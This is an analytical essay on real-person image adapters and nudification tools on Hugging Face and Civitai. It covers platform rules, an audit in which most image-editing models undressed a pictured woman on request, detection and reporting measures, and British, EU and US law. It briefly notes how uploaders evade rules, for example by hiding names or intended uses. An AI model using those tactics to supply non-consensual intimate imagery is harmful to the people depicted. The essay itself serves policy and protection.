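In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face made consent a "core value" of its rules and applied it both to what users see and to how the site's content represents people. The rules themselves are narrower. According to the wording in *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, they restrict sexual content "created without explicit consent", any sexual content involving minors, and privacy violations such as publishing someone's address.

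An adapter trained on red-carpet photographs of an actress and posted with a few portraits doesn't clearly break any of these rules. The file isn't sexual content and doesn't reveal her address. If its page offers nudes of her, it plainly breaks the consent rule, so an uploader can avoid a clear violation by not mentioning that purpose.

Civitai used to have a similar gap because it judged adapters of real people by their sample images instead of by what the adapters could produce. In January 2025, Thorn (2025) listed assessing models before hosting them among the steps Civitai had not yet taken. Civitai banned models of real people four months later.

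The current ban closes that gap, but it also excludes political caricatures and adult performers' adapters of themselves. Hugging Face's narrower rule allows both but leaves up many adapters of people who never agreed to them.

Case-by-case judgment can also be inconsistent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that Hugging Face removed several models that could generate singing in the voice of China's president, Xi Jinping, but left up similar models of Joe Biden. A co-founder justified one removal partly by citing the company's rule against impersonation without consent, which would also have applied to the Biden models.

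Civitai and Hugging Face both ban sexual content involving minors, and Civitai's terms for its work-safe site now say the ban applies to any style. According to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, Hugging Face changed its terms after the regulator's warnings. Account holders must now reduce the risk that others will use their models to make child sexual exploitation material, and Hugging Face must enforce that term when it learns of a breach. The regulator said Australians had downloaded models from hosts like Hugging Face and used them to depict real children, including survivors of abuse.

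The version of the rule in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, captured in August 2026, calls for "appropriate steps" before upload, which leaves a lot to the uploader's judgment. The rule covers child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material but not non-consensual intimate imagery of adults.

### AI Forensics' audit of Hugging Face

In July 2026 the European nonprofit AI Forensics published three tests of Spaces, the small apps that visitors to Hugging Face can run in a browser. Hugging Face then had about 1.5 million Spaces and 2.9 million models. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) started with the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each, and used a language model to review the source code of the nearly 500 that produced images or video. The review found a check on the output in only 3% of them, or about 15 apps, and no check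 on prompts or input pictures in any. Most of the apps with a check used a filter that comes with Stable Diffusion.

The code review covers only what each app's author wrote, so it would miss any refusals built into a model and any filters run by an outside service the app uses. The language model may also have misread some of the code.

For the second test, the researchers took nine models behind the leading image-editing Spaces, gave each an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman, and asked it in six plain words to undress her. Seven of the nine models complied. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests. The researchers made only one request per model, so the test doesn't measure how often each would comply. But they didn't try to get around refusals, so an ordinary visitor could probably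 have done the same.

The third test measured demand. The researchers put up image-editing Spaces of their own, with no hint of sexual content, and recorded what people submitted for a week. Every user got an error message instead of a picture. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages, which Google's Gemma 4 model sorted into categories:

- 73% of the requests, or about 790, were sexual.
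- 83% of the sexual requests, or about 655, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in the picture. Of the people targeted, 95% were women.
- 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 53, targeted a minor.
- Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable person.

The researchers checked some of Gemma's classifications by hand but gave no error rate. Age is probably the least reliable category. Some users stated a child's age in the prompt, but in other cases Gemma had to estimate it from a picture, which software does poorly. The researchers also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people and how many were AI-generated.

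Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because their Spaces weren't marketed as sexual. That is reasonable when comparing them with openly sexual apps, but 73% may not be a lower bound for image editing across the site. Someone who got an error may have reworded the request and tried again, and the researchers recorded no account details that would let them count people rather than requests. An established photo-restoration app with regular users might also get far fewer sexual requests than a new, unexplained one. Even if the true share were half as large, Hugging Face would find it hard to treat this use as a rare accident.

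The audit measured hosted generation, not downloads, so it doesn't show how people use adapters on their own computers. The two problems also need different remedies, because deleting every real-person adapter on the site wouldn't affect these editing tools, which work from a single photograph. Adding filters to Spaces wouldn't affect downloaded models, but it would protect people from anyone who has no suitable computer or doesn't know how to set one up.

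Hugging Face also hosts articles by users. The researchers found some that compared undressing services on price and on how well they preserved the victim's face. Removing these articles requires no new technology, since a moderator can identify them by reading them.

### Hugging Face's reply and a detection prototype

AI Forensics sent Hugging Face its findings before publishing them. Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools had adopted safeguards, and said it was working on it. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform wasn't technically possible. These replies appeared in WIRED, and Senator Margaret Hassan quoted them in a letter to Delangue on 30 July (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

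Hassan asked whether Hugging Face had ever tried either kind of filtering, and what had prevented it. She also asked how the company reviewed Spaces before they went public, how many it had found that could make NCII, how many it had removed, and how a person depicted in such an image could notify it. She set a deadline of 20 August, and no public answer is known. In France, the High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and the police reporting service Pharos, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

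Hugging Face's technical objection has some merit. Civitai can filter its single generator in one place, whereas outside developers write the apps in Hugging Face's Spaces, and each app can handle prompts and pictures differently. But Hugging Face can find out which apps will undress people without inspecting every picture.

On 5 August, an update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) announced a prototype that tests whether an app can produce NCII. The researchers had run it on Spaces, where it automatically found some apps that could. They concluded that this kind of detection is technically feasible, which does not mean that it makes few mistakes.

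The amount of computing looks manageable for a large company. If a tenth of the 1.5 million Spaces handle images, and each test makes ten pictures at nine seconds each, testing them all would take 3,750 hours on one graphics card, or about 16 days on ten. Larger models would take longer, and the company would have to repeat a test whenever an author changed an app. The test can use a picture of an invented adult, which avoids most of the legal trouble of testing for child sexual abuse material.

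Hugging Face could require a filter on any public app that fails testing, and supply one. Ready-made filters already exist, so most developers could add one with little effort. Deleting every app that fails would be a mistake, because seven of the nine leading models failed AI Forensics' own test and people also use them to restore family photographs and remove backgrounds. Apps for lawful adult work would need separate arrangements, because a filter that blocks all nudity would make them useless.

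### Thorn's Safety by Design commitments

Some hosts have already agreed to go further by signing the child-safety principles from Thorn and All Tech Is Human, which cover a model's development, deployment and maintenance. Signatories agree to host models responsibly, release and distribute them only after a child-safety evaluation, and keep their services from spreading harmful tools.

Hugging Face and Civitai both helped write Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which names them as examples of companies that host models built by others. Of the two, only Civitai is among the eleven companies that Portnoff and Simpson list as committed to the principles. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, is also on the list. A company can follow the principles without signing, but then it doesn't have to report its progress to Thorn.

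Civitai was slow to meet the commitments it had signed. Thorn's *Three-Month Report Card* (2024) found that seven of the nine commitments applied to Civitai, and that after three months it had fully met one, made some progress on four and not started on two. In October 2024 the company said it had made no further progress because it had other priorities. By January 2025 it had added checks on generated images.

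### Proof of consent

A proof-of-consent rule would bar anyone from publishing an adapter for a real person's likeness without evidence that the person agreed. The cheapest version, which costs a site almost nothing, puts the whole burden on uploaders. 3DExport's *Real Person Likeness, Deepfake, and AI-Generated Content Policy*, for a marketplace in 3D models, makes users responsible for obtaining explicit consent where the law requires it. Such a policy mainly gives the site grounds to act later.

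A real check takes staff time. Civitai received almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models in December 2024. Checking them at 15 minutes each would have taken about 600 hours, a month's work for nearly four full-time employees. The actual workload would be much smaller, because few of those uploaders could have produced any evidence. A small host could use an outside verification service or, like Civitai, refuse all such adapters.

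The rule would suit actors who license their likeness and adult performers who sell theirs. Before agreeing, they should know that they can withdraw permission for a hosted service, but not for copies people have already downloaded.

Requiring the subject's consent works badly for satire, since a politician is unlikely to approve an unflattering adapter. As a compromise, a site could let people use adapters of major public figures only on its own servers, with sexual output blocked. Satirists would lose the privacy and control of working on their own computers, but they could still produce satire.

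### Screening before publication

Hosts could screen every adapter before anyone can download it. Comparing a file with a list of known abusive ones takes very little computing power, and so does searching its title and description. Even a hobbyist running a small site could reasonably do both.

A site that uses detectors to examine model weights also needs people to review the flagged models, and a volunteer site couldn't easily afford that. Requiring this of every site might close small ones that specialise in, say, architectural drawing, and leave their users dependent on the largest companies.

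Linking a site's duty to its role would be fairer. A site that features an adapter on its front page, takes a share of its sales or runs it for visitors has chosen to do more than store it, and can examine it first. This link would also concentrate expensive checks on the files that reach the most people. A site that grew quickly while claiming only to store files would need watching, since it could still give an abusive adapter thousands of downloads.

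Makers of lawful adult adapters would probably have their work held for review more often than other uploaders, because some detectors more easily mistake it for abuse material. A site should therefore set a time limit for reviews and tell uploaders why a file is being held. Otherwise some of them will post their files on sites that don't check uploads.

### Repeat uploaders and shared hash lists

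Banning people who repeatedly upload abusive adapters takes little effort, and it can remove many files at once because relatively few accounts supply most of them. Civitai told Thorn that by January 2025 it had banned 17,436 accounts for breaking its rules. Transformer found that Hugging Face was slower to ban repeat uploaders.

A banned person can open a new account, so a ban works better if the site also looks for returning users. Invoke told Thorn that it had improved its ability to detect them. Requiring identity documents from everyone would work even better, but many people who make lawful erotic art have good reasons to stay anonymous.

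The site also needs a sensible way to count violations. Someone who archives 10,000 adapters may unknowingly upload 20 that break the rules, while someone else uploads only five, all meant for making fake nudes of classmates. A rule based only on the number of violations would punish the archivist first. A site could instead warn people about accidental violations and give them a chance to fix them, but ban anyone who uploads a deliberate one, such as a celebrity adapter whose file name hides who she is while an outside index names her.

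A ban on one site doesn't stop the same file from appearing on another. Sites can share hashes of files they have removed, as they already do with hashes of abusive images. With a list of hashes from Civitai, Hugging Face could have found the re-uploaded celebrity adapters without waiting for a reporter to do it.

Sharing hashes also spreads mistakes. If one site wrongly lists an adapter, every site that uses the list may reject it, and the maker won't know whom to ask for a correction. So each entry should include a reason and a contact, and sites should be able to remove entries on appeal.

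A shared list of removed adapters should give the reason for each removal. Almost any site should block an adapter that trained reviewers have confirmed was made for child sexual abuse material. But an adapter that Civitai removed only because it depicts a real person might caricature a politician, and another site is free to accept it. Without the reasons, any site that blocked everything on the list would be enforcing Civitai's rule against depicting real people.

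### Reports from the people depicted

No detector can determine whether a woman agreed to an adapter of her likeness, but she can tell the site that she didn't. The site still has to confirm who she is, which is far easier to do for one person than checking millions of files.

Hugging Face's ordinary reporting process is poorly suited to people who find adapters made to depict them. Anyone who reports a repository chooses a reason and writes a description, and the site then opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. That can work for a broken file or a disputed licence. But a woman who reports an adapter of herself would draw strangers' attention to it, and the man who made it might see her report. Hugging Face also accepts reports by email, but she would have to know that. Its policy gives copyright owners a dedicated address and a set procedure for disputes.

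A better reporting process would be private and open to people without an account. The site could block downloads as soon as it received a credible report, then examine the evidence and let the uploader respond without seeing the contact details of the person who made the report. Some false reports will succeed for a while. A politician might report satire, or a rival might report an adult performer who published her own adapter. The site should accept that risk for most files, because it can restore a wrongly blocked file within days, but copies of a harmful file left available may spread permanently. It could treat disputed political work differently, for instance by leaving it up during a quick human review.

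A person depicted without consent would also have to report an adapter to every site, and a removed adapter can reappear anywhere. Harlan and Jo (2026) want common standards and shared systems for finding and removing non-consensual intimate imagery quickly across platforms. Hosts could apply this to adapters by adding a file's hash to a shared list after one verified report, with lack of consent as the stated reason. Small hosts would then benefit from checks done by larger ones.

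A person can't report an adapter that generates images of her if she doesn't know it exists, so reports should add to a hosting site's own checks, not replace them.

### Transparency reports

Outsiders can judge these measures only if sites publish what they do, and even the best-documented site is hard to follow. Thorn's October 2024 summary credited Civitai with preventing over 400 attempts to upload models optimised for AI-generated CSAM. Portnoff and Simpson's report, which covers the year to April 2025, put the figure at 380, even though a running total shouldn't fall. Civitai may have changed how it counted, but Thorn doesn't audit the figures companies supply.

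A large number of removals can mean that a site has become stricter or that it attracts more abuse. It would be more useful to know how long the site took to act on a report, how many times people downloaded the file before then, how often it reappeared after removal, and how many decisions the site reversed on appeal. An outside auditor could check a random sample of reports without publishing any names.

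Large hosts already record downloads and dates, so producing these figures should take little extra work. A small site might handle only three reports a year, and publishing their details could identify the people involved. Such a site could publish a yearly total and keep the details for an auditor. Sites should avoid describing their detectors in enough detail to help uploaders evade them, but they should still publish how many abusive Spaces they found and how many they removed.

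## Laws on images, tools and hosts

A hosting site can ignore its own rules with few consequences, but breaking the law can lead to fines or prison. Most laws on sexual images cover the pictures but not the adapters used to make them. Britain and the European Union have recently passed laws that also cover the tools.

| Law | Conduct covered | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, offences | Publishing NCII, or threatening to | In force since May 2025 |
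| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty | Platforms that leave reported NCII online | In force since 19 May 2026 |
| England and Wales, creation offences | Creating a fake intimate image of an adult, or asking for one | In force since 6 February 2026 |
| England and Wales, nudification tools | Making or supplying a tool | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| UK removal duty | Platforms and search engines that leave reported NCII online | In force since 29 June 2026 |
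| UK, CSAM image generators | Making, possessing or supplying a tool | Passed in April 2026, but not in force in the official text of late August |
| EU AI Act amendment | Supplying or using AI systems that make NCII or CSAM | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| EU Directive 2024/1385 | Publishing NCII | Member states have until 14 June 2027 to adopt it |
| EU Digital Services Act | Hosts that ignore notices of illegal content | Fully in force since February 2024 |

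### Sharing an image

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. It covers real photographs and "digital forgeries", fakes that a reasonable person couldn't tell from an authentic picture. If the person depicted is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publication caused harm or that the publisher intended it to. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the picture depicts a minor.

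An adapter doesn't fit this definition because it doesn't visibly show a person. Publishing fake nudes as samples on its page may be a crime, but removing them would leave the adapter online. If the uploader posts only portraits as samples, the Act doesn't cover anything they have published.

British law also prohibits sharing an intimate image without consent, including a fake that appears to show the person. Directive 2024/1385, the EU's law on violence against women, requires member states to criminalise publishing sexual fakes when this is likely to cause serious harm. Like the American Act, the directive applies to images.

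### Making an image

The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't cover a fake nude of an adult that stays on its maker's computer, although some state laws may.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought two further offences into force in England and Wales on 6 February 2026: creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, and asking someone else to create one. A person who posts a coworker's photographs on a forum and asks for nudes can now commit an offence just by asking. In August 2025, a 4chan user quoted by Medeiros and colleagues had assured others that people in Britain were "safe for now".

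Making AI-generated CSAM was already a crime in Britain and the United States. British law covers realistic "pseudo-photographs" of children as well as some drawings. American federal law covers computer-generated images that look like photographs of a real minor and pictures altered to depict an identifiable child. Prosecutors usually have to prove that more stylised images are obscene.

### Britain's two tool offences

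The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "generator of purported intimate images". The maximum sentence is three years. Possessing such a generator is not an offence. The Act applies to any "thing", including "a program, information in electronic form and a service", so it covers an adapter.

Prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person, knowing all the circumstances, would think that the supplier made or provided the file for making intimate images without consent. They don't have to prove what the supplier intended. The supplier can still escape conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent that use.

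The definition of the offence does not mention consent, which matters only to the supplier's defence. On a literal reading, an adult performer who publishes an adapter for making nudes of herself has supplied a generator. She would have a good defence because she agreed to be depicted, but she would have to prove it.

Section 72 of the Act makes it a separate offence to make, possess or supply anything "made or adapted for use" in creating CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Having taken reasonable steps is not a defence. However, people accused of possessing or supplying a file have a defence if they prove that they didn't know what it was and had no reason to suspect. Someone who received it unasked also has a defence if they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time.

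The CSAM tool offence will apply throughout the United Kingdom, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of it came into force on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In late August, the official text still listed the offence as not in force.

Two other sections that were not yet in force in August cover people who may never handle an adapter. One extends the offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" to written advice on making CSAM. The other sets a maximum sentence of ten years in prison for running, maintaining or moderating an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual exploitation. These sections could apply to people who write guides or run archives, but only where children are involved. The Act has no matching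 offence for guides to making fake nudes of adults.

### The EU's ban on nudification systems

The EU's ban begins on 2 December 2026, according to the adopted text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), also gives December 2026. Medeiros and colleagues wrote that the EU had put the ban off until at least December 2027. That is when separate rules for some high-risk AI systems take effect, which may explain the discrepancy.

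The ban applies to AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or that generate CSAM. A provider may not put such a system on the market in either of these situations:

- The provider intends the system to make this material.
- People can foreseeably and repeatedly get this material from the system "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

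The highest fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

The AI Act exempts much open-source software from its other rules, but not from its prohibitions, so the ban still applies to developers who release weights for free. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that people report. According to the European Union's explanatory text, what is reasonable depends on how the provider distributed the system, such as through an open-source release. A developer that has released weights could at least fix the next version and warn hosts about the old one.

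It is much less clear how the ban treats adapters, which the regulation never mentions. The AI Act distinguishes a model from a "system", which also needs other components such as a user interface. An uploader could argue that an adapter is only part of a model, so it can't be a system. A regulator could reply that someone who publishes an adapter with instructions for loading it supplies the last piece of a system. The ban is only days old, so a court may not settle this for years.

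The AI Act's general definitions also limit how far the ban covers hobbyists. Supplying a system counts as putting it on the market only "in the course of a commercial activity", although supplying a free product can be commercial. The Act's rules for users exclude personal, non-professional activity. A volunteer who gives away adapters and a man at home who makes fake nudes of his neighbour may therefore both fall outside the ban, which would leave them to national criminal law.

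### American law on suppliers

The United States has no federal offence specifically for supplying an adapter or a nudify app. Prosecutors can charge someone with helping another person commit a crime, but they must prove that the helper meant to help. Medeiros and colleagues complain that American law exempts tool developers, people who teach others to make fakes, and people who request them.

California's Assembly Bill 621, in force since January 2026, lets victims sue anyone who knowingly facilitates sexual deepfakes or recklessly aids in making or sharing them. A company that provides essential services to a deepfake pornography service is also presumed to have broken the law if it continues for more than 30 days after receiving evidence of what that service does.

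A Minnesota bill, as introduced in 2025, would have required sites and apps to stop people in the state from using nudification tools, with penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Because it would penalize downloads as well as use, a law of this kind could cover a tool that runs on the user's own computer.

State laws like these may be less effective against hosting sites than against the companies that make nudify apps. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects websites from most civil claims over material their users post. A site that only stores an adapter would probably rely on this protection. The protection is less certain for a site that runs the adapter and produces the picture itself.

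### What hosts must do

Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The duty applies to public websites that mainly provide a forum for users' content, which seems to describe Civitai well. This definition may also cover Hugging Face, although the company could argue that it mainly provides software tools.

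A woman can use this procedure to remove a fake nude from an adapter's page, but not to remove the adapter itself. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the procedure. Medeiros and colleagues warn that relying on a single federal agency risks selective enforcement.

Britain's 48-hour duty also covers only images, but it goes somewhat further. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a platform must also remove other content it identifies as "the same, or substantially the same", so cropping a picture would not necessarily prevent its removal. The duty extends to search engines, and people who report an image must have access to a faster complaints procedure.

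The British tool offences also give hosts a reason to remove adapters. A site that stores a user's file doesn't commit an offence if it didn't know what the file was when the user uploaded it and removes it promptly on finding out. A host that receives a convincing report about an abusive adapter and does nothing loses that protection. The exemption covers storing a file, so it may not protect a site that also runs the adapter for visitors or pays someone to make it.

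The Digital Services Act works in a similar way but covers all kinds of illegal content. Every host that serves people in the EU must let anyone report material electronically. A host is treated as knowing about illegal material once a notice makes the illegality clear without a detailed legal examination, and it can then become liable if it doesn't act promptly. The law's definition of illegal content includes files that are illegal to distribute, so a notice can be about an adapter. Hosts must also tell uploaders why they removed a file, and larger platforms must suspend people who often post obviously illegal content.

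The Digital Services Act bars governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything users upload. A volunteer's "Test model" could therefore stay up lawfully until somebody works out what it is and reports it. The AI Act amendment adds little for sites that only store files, since they normally neither put a system on the market nor use it. A site that offers its own generator is much more likely to count as a provider.

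### Four files under three legal systems

The table applies these laws to four files: a general base model, an adapter that adds sexual content but depicts no real person, an adapter that depicts a real woman and whose page shows only portraits, and an adapter made to generate CSAM.

| File | United States | England and Wales | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| General base model | Lawful | Lawful unless the circumstances suggest that the developer supplied it for making intimate fakes | Depends on how easily it makes prohibited images, and on its safeguards |
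| Sexual-content adapter | Generally lawful if the content involves only adults | Depends on how the uploader presents it | Probably lawful unless people can easily use it on real people |
| Real-person adapter with innocent samples | No federal offence in supplying the file alone | Depends on the circumstances | Depends on its purpose and safeguards, and on whether it counts as a system |
| CSAM adapter | No specific federal offence for the tool, but the training images and output are illegal | A crime to make, possess or supply once the new offence is in force | Banned if it counts as a system and the supply is commercial |

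**The base model.** The EU ban could affect some current image-editing models. In AI Forensics' test, seven of nine models undressed a woman in a picture when asked in plain words. Because this result is foreseeable and requires no technical change to the model, the legality of releasing such a model depends on its safeguards. The regulation's explanatory text lists data cleaning, refusal training and filters as possible measures. Under that text, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A developer that has tested its model, as Black Forest Labs did with FLUX.2, can show a regulator the results.

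The ban is harder to apply to a model that makes fake nudes only after someone trains it further. Creţu and colleagues restored abilities that filtering had removed from their experimental models in 16 minutes. If a "significant technical modification" means a substantial change to the model, fine-tuning probably qualifies, and the original developer has not broken the ban. If it means a change that takes significant effort, 16 minutes of work may not qualify. Loading a ready-made adapter takes even less effort. For developers of open-weight models, the meaning of this phrase is probably the most important uncertainty in the ban.

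An adapter that makes nudity look more realistic could be legal or illegal in England depending on its download page. If the page shows invented adults, a reasonable person would probably think the adapter was for ordinary pornography. If the page recommends combining it with a real-person adapter, it looks more like part of a nudification tool. If the adapter has different pages on Civitai's .com and .red sites, a court should look at both, since it must consider all the circumstances.

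The EU ban covers only realistic images of identifiable people, so an adapter for cartoon pornography falls well outside it. The ban could still cover an adapter that undresses people in uploaded photographs, even though nobody trained it on a particular person.

American federal law doesn't prohibit supplying an adapter that could make fake nudes of an actress if the adapter's page shows only portraits. In England, showing only portraits doesn't rule out prosecution. A prosecutor could point to a recommended base model that is known for pornography, the uploader's posts on a deepfake forum, or a file name that hides whom the adapter depicts. A fan who posts one adapter of a favourite singer on a work-safe site faces much less legal risk.

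In the EU, a provider's instructions, advertising and public statements help determine a system's intended purpose, which gives uploaders a reason to keep quiet about sexual uses. If fake nudes are a foreseeable result, silence helps less and the uploader needs safeguards. An adapter can't contain a filter, so the most realistic safeguard may be to offer it only on a hosted service that blocks sexual images. British suppliers could use the same arrangement as evidence that they took reasonable steps. If courts agree, the law will give people a strong reason not to release adapters of real people for download.

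Someone who trained the CSAM adapter on abuse images has already committed a crime by possessing them, whatever the law on tools. The new British offence will matter more for people who receive the finished adapter. Without that offence, police who find the adapter but no images may have a weak case. They could argue that the weights amount to stored images, especially if the adapter has memorised some, but they would have to persuade a court.

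British law provides a defence for people who had no reason to suspect what a file was, and this protects some careless collectors. A volunteer might copy 10,000 adapters and unknowingly include one that somebody made to generate CSAM and labelled as an art style. Once a site or the police warned the volunteer about that adapter, keeping it would be a serious risk.

**Deleting the adapter after a conviction.** The British Act also provides for image deletion orders, not yet in force in late August, which will let courts order people convicted of certain intimate-image offences to delete pictures of the victim. The definition of a picture includes stored data "capable of conversion into" one. This probably doesn't cover an adapter, which makes new pictures instead of restoring an old one. If it doesn't, an offender could obey the order by deleting every fake and still keep the file he used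 to make them. Parliament could easily fix this by including tools in the orders.

### Permission to test

Laws against making CSAM can also stop developers from checking whether their safeguards prevent it. Lord Hanson, a British Home Office minister, gave this reason for changing the law. Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that without testing, developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail".

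The British Act lets the government authorise particular testers. The government can make regulations that give them a defence when they investigate whether a tool was made for prohibited material, or test whether it can produce any. It can also set conditions, charge fees and withdraw permission. It has held this power since 29 June 2026, but testers have the defence only if the regulations have been made and they are individually authorised.

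The planned defence covers the offences of possessing a CSAM generator and creating a fake intimate image of an adult, but the Act's list omits the new offence of making or supplying a nudification tool. This could matter to researchers who fine-tune a model to test whether its protection against nudity survives. They would be adapting the model so that it could make intimate images, though they could argue that no reasonable person would think they had adapted it for that use. The minister can add the offence to the list by regulation, and should do so before authorising this kind of research.

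The EU amendment leaves more to national law. Its ban on CSAM systems doesn't apply where a country recognises a "without right" defence, and the explanatory text lists red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) as a legitimate use. A laboratory may therefore be allowed to run a test in one member state that would be a crime in another. US federal law offers no such protection, so examining adapters without generating images remains the safer choice there.

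### The argument over tool liability

Medeiros and colleagues make the main case for holding toolmakers responsible. They argue that recent laws punish people who share fakes but don't address the tools that make fakes easy to create. They want liability to extend to suppliers, teachers and people who request images. Ding and Suresh make a similar argument in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025), which describes open-source face-swapping models and nearly 200 nudification programs as a connected system that existing governance fails to control.

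The strongest practical reason for making it an offence to supply these models is that they have far fewer suppliers than users. According to Hawkins and colleagues' figures, Civitai's "Celebrity" models averaged more than 5,000 downloads per uploader. Deterring one active uploader could therefore prevent a great deal of use, much of it in private, where police would never see it. A supply offence also lets police act before anyone has made an image.

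The gap has narrowed since Medeiros and colleagues collected their data in 2025. England and Wales have now made it illegal to create an image or to supply a tool, and the EU's ban has begun. These laws are too new for anyone to know whether they have reduced abuse.

A law on tools can restrict people who have done nothing wrong. Illustrators need to draw nudes, and editing models that can remove a coat can often remove a shirt. Medeiros and colleagues themselves warn against overly restrictive rules, and cite online age checks as a child-protection measure with much wider effects. A requirement to match state-of-the-art safeguards may also be easy for a company with a testing budget to meet but very hard for a student who releases a small model. The EU's rule that safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system should help, but only if regulators apply it leniently to small developers.

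Free-speech objections are strongest in the United States, where courts have sometimes treated computer code as protected speech. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on virtual child pornography made without real children, though obscene material remains unprotected. A law against publishing any adapter trained to depict a real person would probably be struck down because it would also ban political satire. A law limited to tools for making realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent would have a better chance of surviving. The EU's ban has roughly these limits, and its explanatory text cites them to justify restricting free expression.

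If prosecutors have to prove that an uploader meant people to make fake nudes, anyone careful enough to post only portraits may escape conviction. England's reasonable-person test avoids this, but it could send a naive hobbyist to prison for a use they never thought about. Civil penalties or an order to take the file down would be a fairer response to carelessness. Prison makes more sense for people who knew what they were supplying. Prosecutors can often prove that knowledge from an uploader's forum posts, titles and earlier uploads.

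Police can't prosecute an uploader they can't identify, and nearly everyone on 4chan posts anonymously. Uploaders on hosting sites are easier to identify because their accounts often have an email address, payment records or a long upload history. Tool liability will therefore probably work better against people who sell adapters or want credit for them than against those who share files by torrent.

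### Makers and hosts abroad

Someone in one country can upload an adapter to a server in another and share it with people everywhere. Britain's tool offences cover some conduct abroad, but mainly conduct by British nationals and organisations. If an American uploads an adapter from Texas, a British prosecutor will have little chance of bringing them to trial, even if British users download it.

The EU's laws apply to foreign companies that supply systems or offer hosting services to people in the EU. Fines are a credible threat to a company with European customers, such as Hugging Face, which has offices in Paris, but much less of a threat to an anonymous archive with no income.

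The dispute between 4chan and Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, shows how difficult enforcement can be. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer requests for information. By then 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, arguing that British rules couldn't override its right to free speech. Even if a fine is lawful in the regulator's own country, the regulator needs foreign courts to help collect it.

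Some sites withdraw from a country instead of fighting its rules. In July 2025, Civitai announced that it would block visitors from the United Kingdom because of the burden of complying with the Online Safety Act. Blocking probably keeps out many casual visitors, but people can still get in by using a virtual private network to hide their location. It also doesn't protect a British woman if the site hosts an adapter that reproduces her likeness. People in other countries can still download the adapter, and she may find it harder to check whether it is there.

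Medeiros and colleagues want countries to adopt matching liability rules, because users in places with lax laws can supply users elsewhere. This looks achievable for CSAM, since most governments already agree the images should be illegal and police already cooperate across borders. Agreement on fake sexual images of adults will be harder while the United States mainly punishes publication and England also punishes creation. Until then, payment companies and large hosts may have more influence over foreign uploaders than most police forces do.
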